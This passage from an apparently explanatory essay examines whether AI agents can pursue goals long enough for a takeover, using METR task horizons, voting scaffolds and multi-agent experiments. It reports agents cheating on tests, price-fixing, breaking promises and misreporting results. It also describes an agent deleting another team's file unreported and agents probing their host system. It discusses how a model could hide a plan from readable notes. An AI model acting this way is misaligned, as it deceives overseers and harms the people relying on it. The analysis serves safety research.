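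Inconsistent behaviour may also become a less reliable sign that a model lacks a steady aim. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Surveys and repeated tests examine what a model writes or does, so they could miss an aim that it has not yet stated or had a chance to act on. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

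## Whether longer task horizons measure persistence towards a goal

In 2023, the best AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person a few minutes. By early 2026, they were completing some that take a person a working day. An agent can complete longer tasks because it knows more and makes fewer mistakes, without being any better at keeping to an aim. Longer task horizons therefore don't by themselves show that agents are becoming more persistent, or that they will be able to keep to an aim for the months or years that a slow takeover would need.

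### How METR measures a task horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first works out how long a task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that one person completes in two hours and another in eight counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

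An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours if β is 1, but only about 4 hours if β is 0.6.

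A task horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works. Agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Such work requires some persistence, so the measure is relevant to takeover even though METR designed it for something else.

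### Fast growth, weaker judgement

METR's first results showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. After adding tasks in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and her forecast looked much too low.

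By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. On work that a program can check, horizons are still growing exponentially, doubling roughly every four months.

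Models did less well on the new tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is again likely because such work is hard to check, and so hard to train for.

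Epoch AI, a research organisation, found much the same when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The paper counts this as a failure because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two, and again none met the standard.

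One of the October failures shows why persistence alone wouldn't have helped. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An agent that makes this kind of mistake early in a long plan can work diligently for months on a false assumption.

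A takeover plan would depend heavily on judgements that nobody can check quickly, such as whom to trust and when to act, so these results are more relevant to takeover than the headline horizon is. But they are a weak basis for lasting reassurance. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Work moves from "rejected" to "automated" when a model meets the last few requirements, so a model that has failed consistently can suddenly start to succeed.

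### Is an hour always an hour?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether a tenfold increase in an agent's horizon reflects the same gain in ability wherever the agent started. They applied item-response theory to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. This method, from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from who answered what correctly. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are tasks.

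Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, as METR assumes, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI system that could do the three-minute tasks was therefore close to doing the half-hour ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, required a much larger improvement. Some of the apparent surge in horizons took place in the 2-to-30-minute range, where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

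Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores themselves, which don't have to be in units of time. After they rescaled the scores, the scores almost exactly matched the horizons from METR's kind of curve, more closely than their own improved horizon estimates did. They suggest that METR's method may inadvertently measure general ability at software tasks. If so, the rise in horizons is good evidence that agents have become more capable, and greater persistence is only one of many possible causes.

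The longest tasks also make horizons harder to estimate. In the January suite, people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and no task was longer than 30 hours. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which makes the best agents look better than they are. Excluding the tasks METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven.

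The curve fit can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its record improves. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### Half-lives

Why would an agent that can do an eight-hour task fail a 16-hour one, if the second is just two of the first in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent runs the same risk of ruining a task in every minute of human time that the task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

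S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. If a task consists of many steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake in any of them, an agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the same assumptions, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25.

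The people METR hired didn't fit the model as well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant risk of failure would have reduced their success rate to about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought they might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

In February 2026, he abandoned the constant risk for AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

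S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, against about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent ten hours into a task is about 40% as likely to fail in the next minute as it was after one hour. A person is about 23% as likely.

Newer models had longer horizons because their risk of failure was lower throughout a task, while k hardly changed. If k reflects how well an agent recovers and carries on, the ability that most resembles persistence, then that ability improved little between 2023 and early 2026, even though agents improved greatly overall.

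That conclusion needs a lot of caution, because k can fall below 1 for reasons unrelated to recovery. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure within each task. Its average success rate across all tasks falls to 50% at about 2.6 hours. From that figure, the half-life model would predict 7% success at ten hours, but the true average is 25%, since the agent still completes half of the easier tasks. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent gets more reliable as a task goes on. Ord pointed out this effect in 2025. It also occurs when researchers pool people of differing skill, which may explain part of the gap between people and AI.

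The curves also compare separate tasks of different lengths and don't show when an agent went wrong. If agents lost track of their aim at random, we would expect repeated runs of one task to end differently. For a task with an even chance of success, six runs would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, across all the AI systems, the runs in 83% of sets either all succeeded or all failed, while METR's kind of curve implies about 60%.

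This consistency in errors suggests that many failures happen because the agent can't do something the task requires. An agent could also give up at the same obstacle every time, so the pattern doesn't rule out poor persistence, but it does make random lapses of attention a poor explanation for most failures.

### A year's work at a 40-hour horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, and attempts a task that would take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. The task is 50 times as long as the horizon, so the half-life model gives a success rate of 2^(−50). With k at 0.6, the exponent is 50^0.6, or about 10.5, so the success rate is about 2^(−10.5). The table also shows the 99% horizon, the task length at which the agent would fail one time in a hundred.

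| Curve | Chance of completing 2,000 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (k = 1) | about 1 in 10^15 | 35 minutes |
| Falling risk, typical agent (k = 0.6) | 1 in 1,400 | 2 minutes |
| Falling risk, people (k = 0.37) | 1 in 19 | 1.5 seconds |
| METR's curve with β = 1 | 1 in 51 | 24 minutes |

All four rows describe an agent with the same 50% horizon. METR's β of 1 roughly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but not by enough to choose between them, and that their predictions differ greatly for very long and very short tasks. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The third row shows why predictions at these extremes mean little, since a competent person with a 40-hour horizon would surely not fail one in a hundred tasks lasting a second and a half.

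These data therefore don't show whether an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a realistic chance of completing a year's work or practically none. Arguments for safety that compound a small risk of error over thousands of steps depend on the first row, which Ord no longer defends.

Continued growth could make the dispute less important. Raising the 50% horizon from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at four months per doubling. But this extrapolation is no safer than the others. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty will stay the same for much longer tasks, and they think the tasks needed to test this will be hard to build.

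### What the tasks leave out

The professionals METR hired had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half by its measure. Presumably the same people hold down jobs, bring up children and repay 25-year mortgages. They did badly on long tasks because the work was unfamiliar, they had only the instructions to go on and they were trying to be quick. Their horizon measures what they can do under those conditions, so we can't infer from it how long they pursue their goals. The same is true of an AI agent with a horizon of 40 hours.

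METR also gives the agent its goal, and the agent doesn't have to keep that goal after the task ends. When an agent tries to fool the scorer instead of doing the work, human reviewers check the run and may change its score. This is sensible for measuring useful ability, but an agent could pursue the wrong aim with great persistence and get a lower time horizon as a result.

Ord points out that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and put few limits on resources, so nobody in them tried to stop the AI. An AI system attempting a takeover would face people who could change passwords, cut off its computing power or lie to it, and it would probably have to hide what it was doing. Secrecy makes ordinary work harder, because an agent that can't leave honest notes for itself has to disguise its purpose in them or remember it some other way.

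Mistakes also do more lasting damage outside a test. METR starts each attempt afresh, so an agent that wrecks its files in one run has them back in the next. Someone who tries to take over a country and fails usually can't try again under the same conditions. An average success rate over many runs still helps predict whether a first attempt will succeed, but it doesn't measure how a failure would harm later attempts.

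Task length also differs from calendar time, since an agent that works several times faster than a person might finish a 2,000-hour task in a couple of months. Some parts of a takeover, such as writing malicious software, could speed up in this way, but others would have to wait for an election, a building project or a rival's decision. The agent would then have to resume the same aim after long periods in which nothing relevant happens, and METR's tasks include no such periods.

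Some of these omissions make a takeover look easier than it would be, but one makes it look harder. METR's long tasks are ones that people can't easily split up. Much of the work in a takeover might be divisible, in which case an agent with a 40-hour horizon could contribute to a far longer plan.

### Running a shop and resisting distraction

Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs published in 2025, tests persistence more directly. An agent runs a vending machine business for months of simulated time. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, much like the purchasing agent with its two warehouses. Each step is easy, so an agent that fails has usually lost track of what it was doing.

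Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and rarely recovered. In one run, Sonnet decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The collapses weren't clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

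Later models did much better. In a second version of the simulation, which lasts a year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in early 2026. It was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. It promised a refund that it never paid, and it organised price-fixing when it competed with other models. This demonstrates lasting pursuit of a goal better than any task horizon does, and one line of instructions was enough to produce it. But this was a simulation, and Andon Labs had assigned the goal.

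An agent given a task such as running a shop faces few serious competing goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal at the start, then put them in situations that favoured competing goals. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a tendency to continue patterns in the record of past actions, which grew as the record lengthened.

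This kind of drift could weaken or strengthen a dangerous aim. An agent that secretly meant to gain power but spent three months booking freight might gradually lose that aim and only book freight. An agent that spent three months getting around security checks because a task seemed to require it might keep doing so after the reason had gone, so the behaviour would persist without the original goal. The models in this study are two years old, and 100,000 tokens is far fewer than the more than 20 million in a single run of Vending-Bench.

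### Two agents with the same horizon

Suppose a manager takes two AI purchasing agents, each with a time horizon of 2,000 hours, off a packaging project halfway through and has them buy office furniture instead. Both do the new job equally well, but the first drops the packaging project completely while the second keeps looking for ways to return to it. METR's test would give them the same score because it never takes a task away from an agent halfway through.

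A longer horizon is therefore evidence mainly for one premise of the takeover argument, that agents can plan and act over long periods. The trend makes it harder to argue that agents lose track of what they are doing too easily to finish anything ambitious. But a longer horizon doesn't show whether an agent has goals of its own, how far ahead those goals reach or whether the agent would keep pursuing them after being told to stop. The most relevant cases for that last question come from outside METR's tests, such as the agent that invented a user to argue with a GitHub maintainer, though even that agent was trying to finish the task it had been given.

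A short horizon also does not guarantee safety. A quick takeover, if one were possible, might involve less work than a large software project. An agent that fails most year-long tasks on its own may also do better with good notes and a second agent to check them.

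## How scaffolding and teamwork make unreliable models carry out long plans

Companies finish projects even when the people working on them leave, because they keep files, set deadlines and hire replacements. Engineers have built similar supports around AI models, and these systems can work toward a goal for much longer than a single run of the model.

### Persistence outside the model

A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent that works in sessions starts each one without knowing what happened in the last. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of work at Anthropic, describes two common failures. Some agents tried to build an entire program in one session, ran out of working memory and left behind half-finished code with no notes. Others, starting a later session, found some of the work done and wrongly declared the whole project finished.

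Anthropic dealt with this by having one agent turn the original request into a list of tasks. A second agent then worked through the list one feature at a time and left files for its successor. According to a talk at AI Engineer's 2026 European conference, these files included a progress report, the code history, a project setup script, and a list of features showing whether each one passed its tests. A later version uses one agent to plan, one to do the work and one to criticise it. InfoQ (2026) reported that each run involves five to fifteen rounds of revision and can take up to four hours.

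The purchasing agent's packaging project could run the same way. A file could list 40 products that need cheaper boxes, and a simple program could start a new session every morning until all 40 are marked done. The model would have to pursue the goal for only one day at a time, because the file and the program would keep the project going until December, even if the company switched to a different model each month.

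Some of these supports become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that scaffolding contains assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its memory limit, so engineers added software that reset its memory. When a newer model no longer needs such help, more of the system's persistence lies in the model. This makes the system harder to control, because a habit acquired in training is much harder to remove than a task list.

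### The arithmetic of voting

A model with good notes can still make mistakes. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps that must all be done correctly, and the model gets each step wrong 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Repeating the whole plan until it worked would take about 23,000 attempts on average, and someone would have to recognise the successful one.

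Catching mistakes at each step takes much less work. If three copies answer independently and the majority decides, the step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. This happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which gives the whole plan a 74% chance of success. With five copies, the chance is 99%.

These figures assume that the copies make mistakes independently. But copies of one model have the same training and may misread the same instruction in the same way. Suppose one error in ten is shared, so that all the copies are wrong together on 0.1% of steps:

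| Copies voting on each step | Plan succeeds if all errors are independent | Plan succeeds if one error in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 36.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 36.8% |

More votes can't raise the chance of success above 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Voting removes only the errors that vary from copy to copy, just as averaging o4-mini's answers reduced their variance but not their bias. To do better, the system needs voters that fail in different ways, such as different models, or a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

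### A million correct moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In 2025, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

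Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate agent. Each agent received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

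If a model is right with probability p on each step, and the system waits for a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s steps right is

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

This assumes that all wrong votes go to the same answer, the worst case for independent errors. For a model with a 1% error rate, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 99, so a far longer task needs only slightly more voting.

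The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model that made fewer errors than this, and completed the puzzle without a mistake. The model's errors were close to independent, and in two earlier trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong in both. But a few moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

This is strong evidence that completing a long chain of steps doesn't require a model that is reliable over the whole chain. But the task was close to the best possible case for the method. The researchers supplied a strategy that was known to work, each position fitted into a short prompt, and every move had one correct answer that the agents could state identically. No opponent was undoing the agents' moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software could solve the same puzzle with a few lines of code, though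 their purpose was to test the agents.

### Plans that are hard to divide

Dividing a plan can also make it less likely to succeed. If an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task, using a fresh agent for each part means that every part starts where the risk is highest. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and the falling risk typical of AI agents has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of completing a 2,000-hour task. If the task is instead split among 50 fresh agents, and each has one attempt at a 40-hour part and an even chance of completing it, the chance that they all succeed is about 1 in 10^15.

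How much this matters depends on why the risk appears to fall. If the agent learns about the job as it works, its successors lose that knowledge unless it leaves very good notes. But if the risk appears to fall only because the average mixes easy tasks with hard ones, dividing the work loses nothing.

Dividing a task also lets the system retry one part without repeating the rest. If each of the 50 agents gets up to ten attempts at its part, and a perfect check identifies the successful ones, the whole task succeeds about 95% of the time. Success then depends heavily on the check's accuracy. If the system retries each part until it passes a check that accepts all good work but also 1% of bad work, the chance that all 50 accepted parts are good is about 61%. If the check accepts 10% of bad work, that chance falls below 1%.

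Software can be checked with a set of tests, but open-ended strategy rarely has anything similar. If ten agents recommend which official to approach for help, they may each name a different person, and even if most of them agree, they may be wrong. The system might not discover the mistake for months, and by then the official may have called the police. Another agent can critique the plan, but it may share the planner's blind spots or believe a persuasive but false report.

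Meyerson and colleagues distinguish devising a plan ("insight") from following it ("execution"), and their million-step experiment tested only execution. They have also had agents vote on how to split up a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but arithmetic is much easier to split up than political work. A takeover plan would include some tasks that are easy to divide and some that are hard. Scaffolding could already help a great deal with writing and testing malicious software, but much less with deciding whom to trust.

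### Where the goal is kept

In the packaging project, the goal is written in a file that anyone at the company can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that this arrangement makes AI much safer. They define a language agent as a language model combined with files, written in ordinary sentences, that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each agent records what it observes, picks out the important memories and uses them to plan its day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

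Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give three reasons for expecting such agents to be safer:

- Developers don't have to express a goal as a score. The boat-racing agent that circled through the same targets was maximising points, but a language agent can simply receive the instruction to try to win the race.
- A language agent can tell means from ends. In one experiment, an agent that trained where keys were scarce learned to collect keys as well as open chests, even when it had more keys than it could use. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop when it has enough.
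- People can read the agent's plans and stop it if it starts to seek power.

They illustrated the possible benefit with Carlsmith's estimates, which imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe through loss of control if AI reaches human-level generality. Moderately reducing his probabilities at three steps lowers this to 1.9%, and reducing them further lowers it to 0.05%. The lower figures are what would follow if their argument is right, not independent evidence for it. Yum objected that easily directed agents would also help malicious people. Kirk-Giannini later replied that the original claim concerned only loss of control.

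A more serious objection is that the model may have aims that aren't in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an imaginary "GPT-10" that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own ends. They answer that the model wouldn't know its outputs controlled an agent, and that it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where the plan "would not be secret".

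The first part of that answer no longer holds. Developers now train models to act as agents, and scaffolding often gives them information about their tools and earlier sessions. Critics also pointed out that a model may not have to store its plan. A model consistent enough to reach the same plan every time it faces the same situation could work the plan out again in each session and write down only innocent notes.

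Voting could supply some of that consistency. Suppose 60% of a model's copies vote for an aggressive contract with a supplier and 40% for a cautious one. A system that waits for one option to lead by ten votes will choose the aggressive contract about 98% of the time. Nobody wrote that preference into a file, and a single copy would show it only weakly. The same process would strengthen a good tendency and cancel out aims that differ from copy to copy.

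Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work into very small tasks would make systems safer, because each agent sees and controls little, and separate agents would find it harder to collude. This helps if the people running the system mean well, but an agent that sees only one small step can't tell whether the whole plan is harmful, so it has no reason to refuse.

Readable files make honest mistakes easier to find, but they protect people only if someone reads them in time. Some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack went undetected for weeks. The goal may also become harder to read. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that agents trained as a team will replace teams built from written prompts, and the trained agents' shared habits might not appear in any file.

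### Cheating that spreads between copies

A team could also acquire an aim that nobody assigned if its members copied one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Its instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told it to report any task it couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results:

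| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing no cheat | 32% |

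The rates come from several experiments with somewhat different instructions, so small differences between rows mean little. Lone agents, who had no teammate's example to follow, cheated much more often when they were given one sentence explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents given that sentence, 30 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating, but were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

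These results show that agreement across copies depends heavily on what the copies see. The same model, under the same written rule, behaved quite differently when shown different records. The results also count against relying on plain-language rules alone, since every agent that cheated had been told not to. Voting is also less reliable if voters can read one another's answers, because one voter's mistake may spread to the others.

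But the agreement didn't last. Among fresh agents that took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat, compared with 32% otherwise. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Not every model copied its teammates, either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The experiments provide very little evidence about power-seeking. The agents gained no resources, didn't resist correction and had no opportunity to pursue anything beyond the assigned problem. Many may have read "accepted" as permission, and the code they copied was also an example of the only kind of solution that passed. A willingness to cheat on a test could become dangerous in a more powerful system, but copying a shortcut is very different from adopting a lasting aim.

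*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how such an aim spreads. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to spread an idea, such as concern for whales or AI supremacy over humans. They counted another agent as converted only if it clearly promoted the idea in its own memory file, which would carry the idea into later sessions. In one run, agents converted to AI supremacy stopped coding and began probing the system they were running on.

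Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited for now. They refined the persuasive messages over many rounds and planted the first believer themselves, so the experiment shows how an aim could spread from one committed agent, but not how that agent would acquire it.

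## Whether one persistent system among many is enough

Companies train many different AI systems, and one of them could turn out by chance to be a committed agent. Evidence that AI systems are inconsistent, or drop an aim when a task ends, concerns the typical system. If one unusual system could take over, the danger would remain even if the typical system were harmless. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that knowing how to build safe superintelligent AI wouldn't prevent someone from building a dangerous one.

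### How often an extreme system turns up

Suppose developers independently train 100 systems, and each has a 1% chance of persistently seeking power. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

If a company runs a million copies of one model, the chance that the model seeks power is still 1%, because the company trained it only once. Systems from different companies fall between copies and fully independent systems, since the companies use similar text and similar methods. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all 100 systems seek power, and each system also has a 0.5% chance of developing the tendency by itself. The chance that at least one system seeks power is then about 40%. For the same risk per system, shared flaws make it less likely that at least one system seeks power, but more likely that no sound system is left to oppose the ones that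 do.

The rule about copies is harder to apply when a model's behavior depends on its context. If a model seeks power in only one context out of 100,000, about ten of a million copies in different contexts would do so. But those ten would pose little long-term threat if each stopped seeking power when its context changed.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so a simple yes or no is also too crude. Suppose it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, across independently trained systems:

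| Number of systems | Average position of the most extreme, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that at least one exceeds 3 | Chance that at least one exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Among 10,000 systems, at least one will almost certainly be dangerous if the threshold is three standard deviations above average, but almost certainly none will be if it is five. Nobody knows where the threshold lies or whether the real distribution is normal. Raising the average by one standard deviation would increase the chance that a system passes the higher threshold about as much as training 100 times as many systems, so what people select for may matter more than how many systems they build.

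### Developers train agents that finish tasks

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that developers will favour agents over tools. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user, whereas an agent would also drive.

Part of Gwern's argument is economic. If a person checks every decision and checking takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed of the process. Customers also usually want the result rather than advice on how to get it.

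Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledged that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

The economic argument has held up well. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record, since models still get much of their knowledge from predicting text, which doesn't require them to act.

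This pressure makes the average system more able and more inclined to finish the tasks it starts. It doesn't favour systems that keep pursuing a goal after the task is over, because an AI purchasing agent that kept returning to a project its manager had dropped would be a worse product.

### Users keep agents that appear to get results

Buyers also compare agents and keep the one with the best results, but they can only judge the results they see. Redwood Research reports that when Claude models cheated and overstated their work, they accomplished less but looked better to reviewers.

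Suppose a company tries out 100 purchasing agents. Their apparent savings follow a normal distribution, except that five agents cheat, which adds two standard deviations to their figures. If the company keeps the agent with the highest apparent savings, it will choose one that cheats about 80% of the time. If auditors have a 90% chance of catching each cheat before the company chooses, the chance falls to about 15%. So strong competition can make a rare fault common among the winners, and even good auditing doesn't completely undo this.

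An agent that accumulates permissions, data and budget may get better results, so users could unintentionally favour a mild form of power-seeking. But users drop agents that alarm them, and they would probably drop one that visibly took control of their company's accounts.

### Systems that gain influence are still there later

Christiano describes a third kind of selection in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some patterns of behaviour expand their own influence; his examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to dominate any large system in which they appear, unless something competes with them or suppresses them.

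Training could produce an influence-seeking AI because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training gradually modifies systems that already do well, so it might produce a system that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Even then, if that system understood its intended goal imperfectly, a little more influence-seeking might improve its score as much as a better understanding would.

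Christiano expects these patterns to be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, then seeming trustworthy becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking system. Suppression works only while those doing it can outthink the influence-seeking systems. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to do much of the policing, and the same selection will act on them.

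A made-up example shows how much detection matters. Suppose influence-seeking agents do 1% of a company's work, and each month the amount they do grows by 10% relative to the rest. After about four years, they will be doing half the work. But if the company finds and removes a tenth of them every month, their share slowly falls. In this example, a modest rate of detection is enough to stop their share from growing, provided the agents don't get better at hiding.

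Christiano's argument requires very little coherence. The reasoning behind a pattern could take place inside one machine or be spread across a whole economy of interacting agents. The pattern only has to keep gaining influence, and it can do this without a detailed long-term plan. (The essay also describes a slower loss of control through poor measures, which doesn't depend on influence-seeking.)

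### How much current systems differ

Current models vary widely in at least one kind of misconduct. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

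| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
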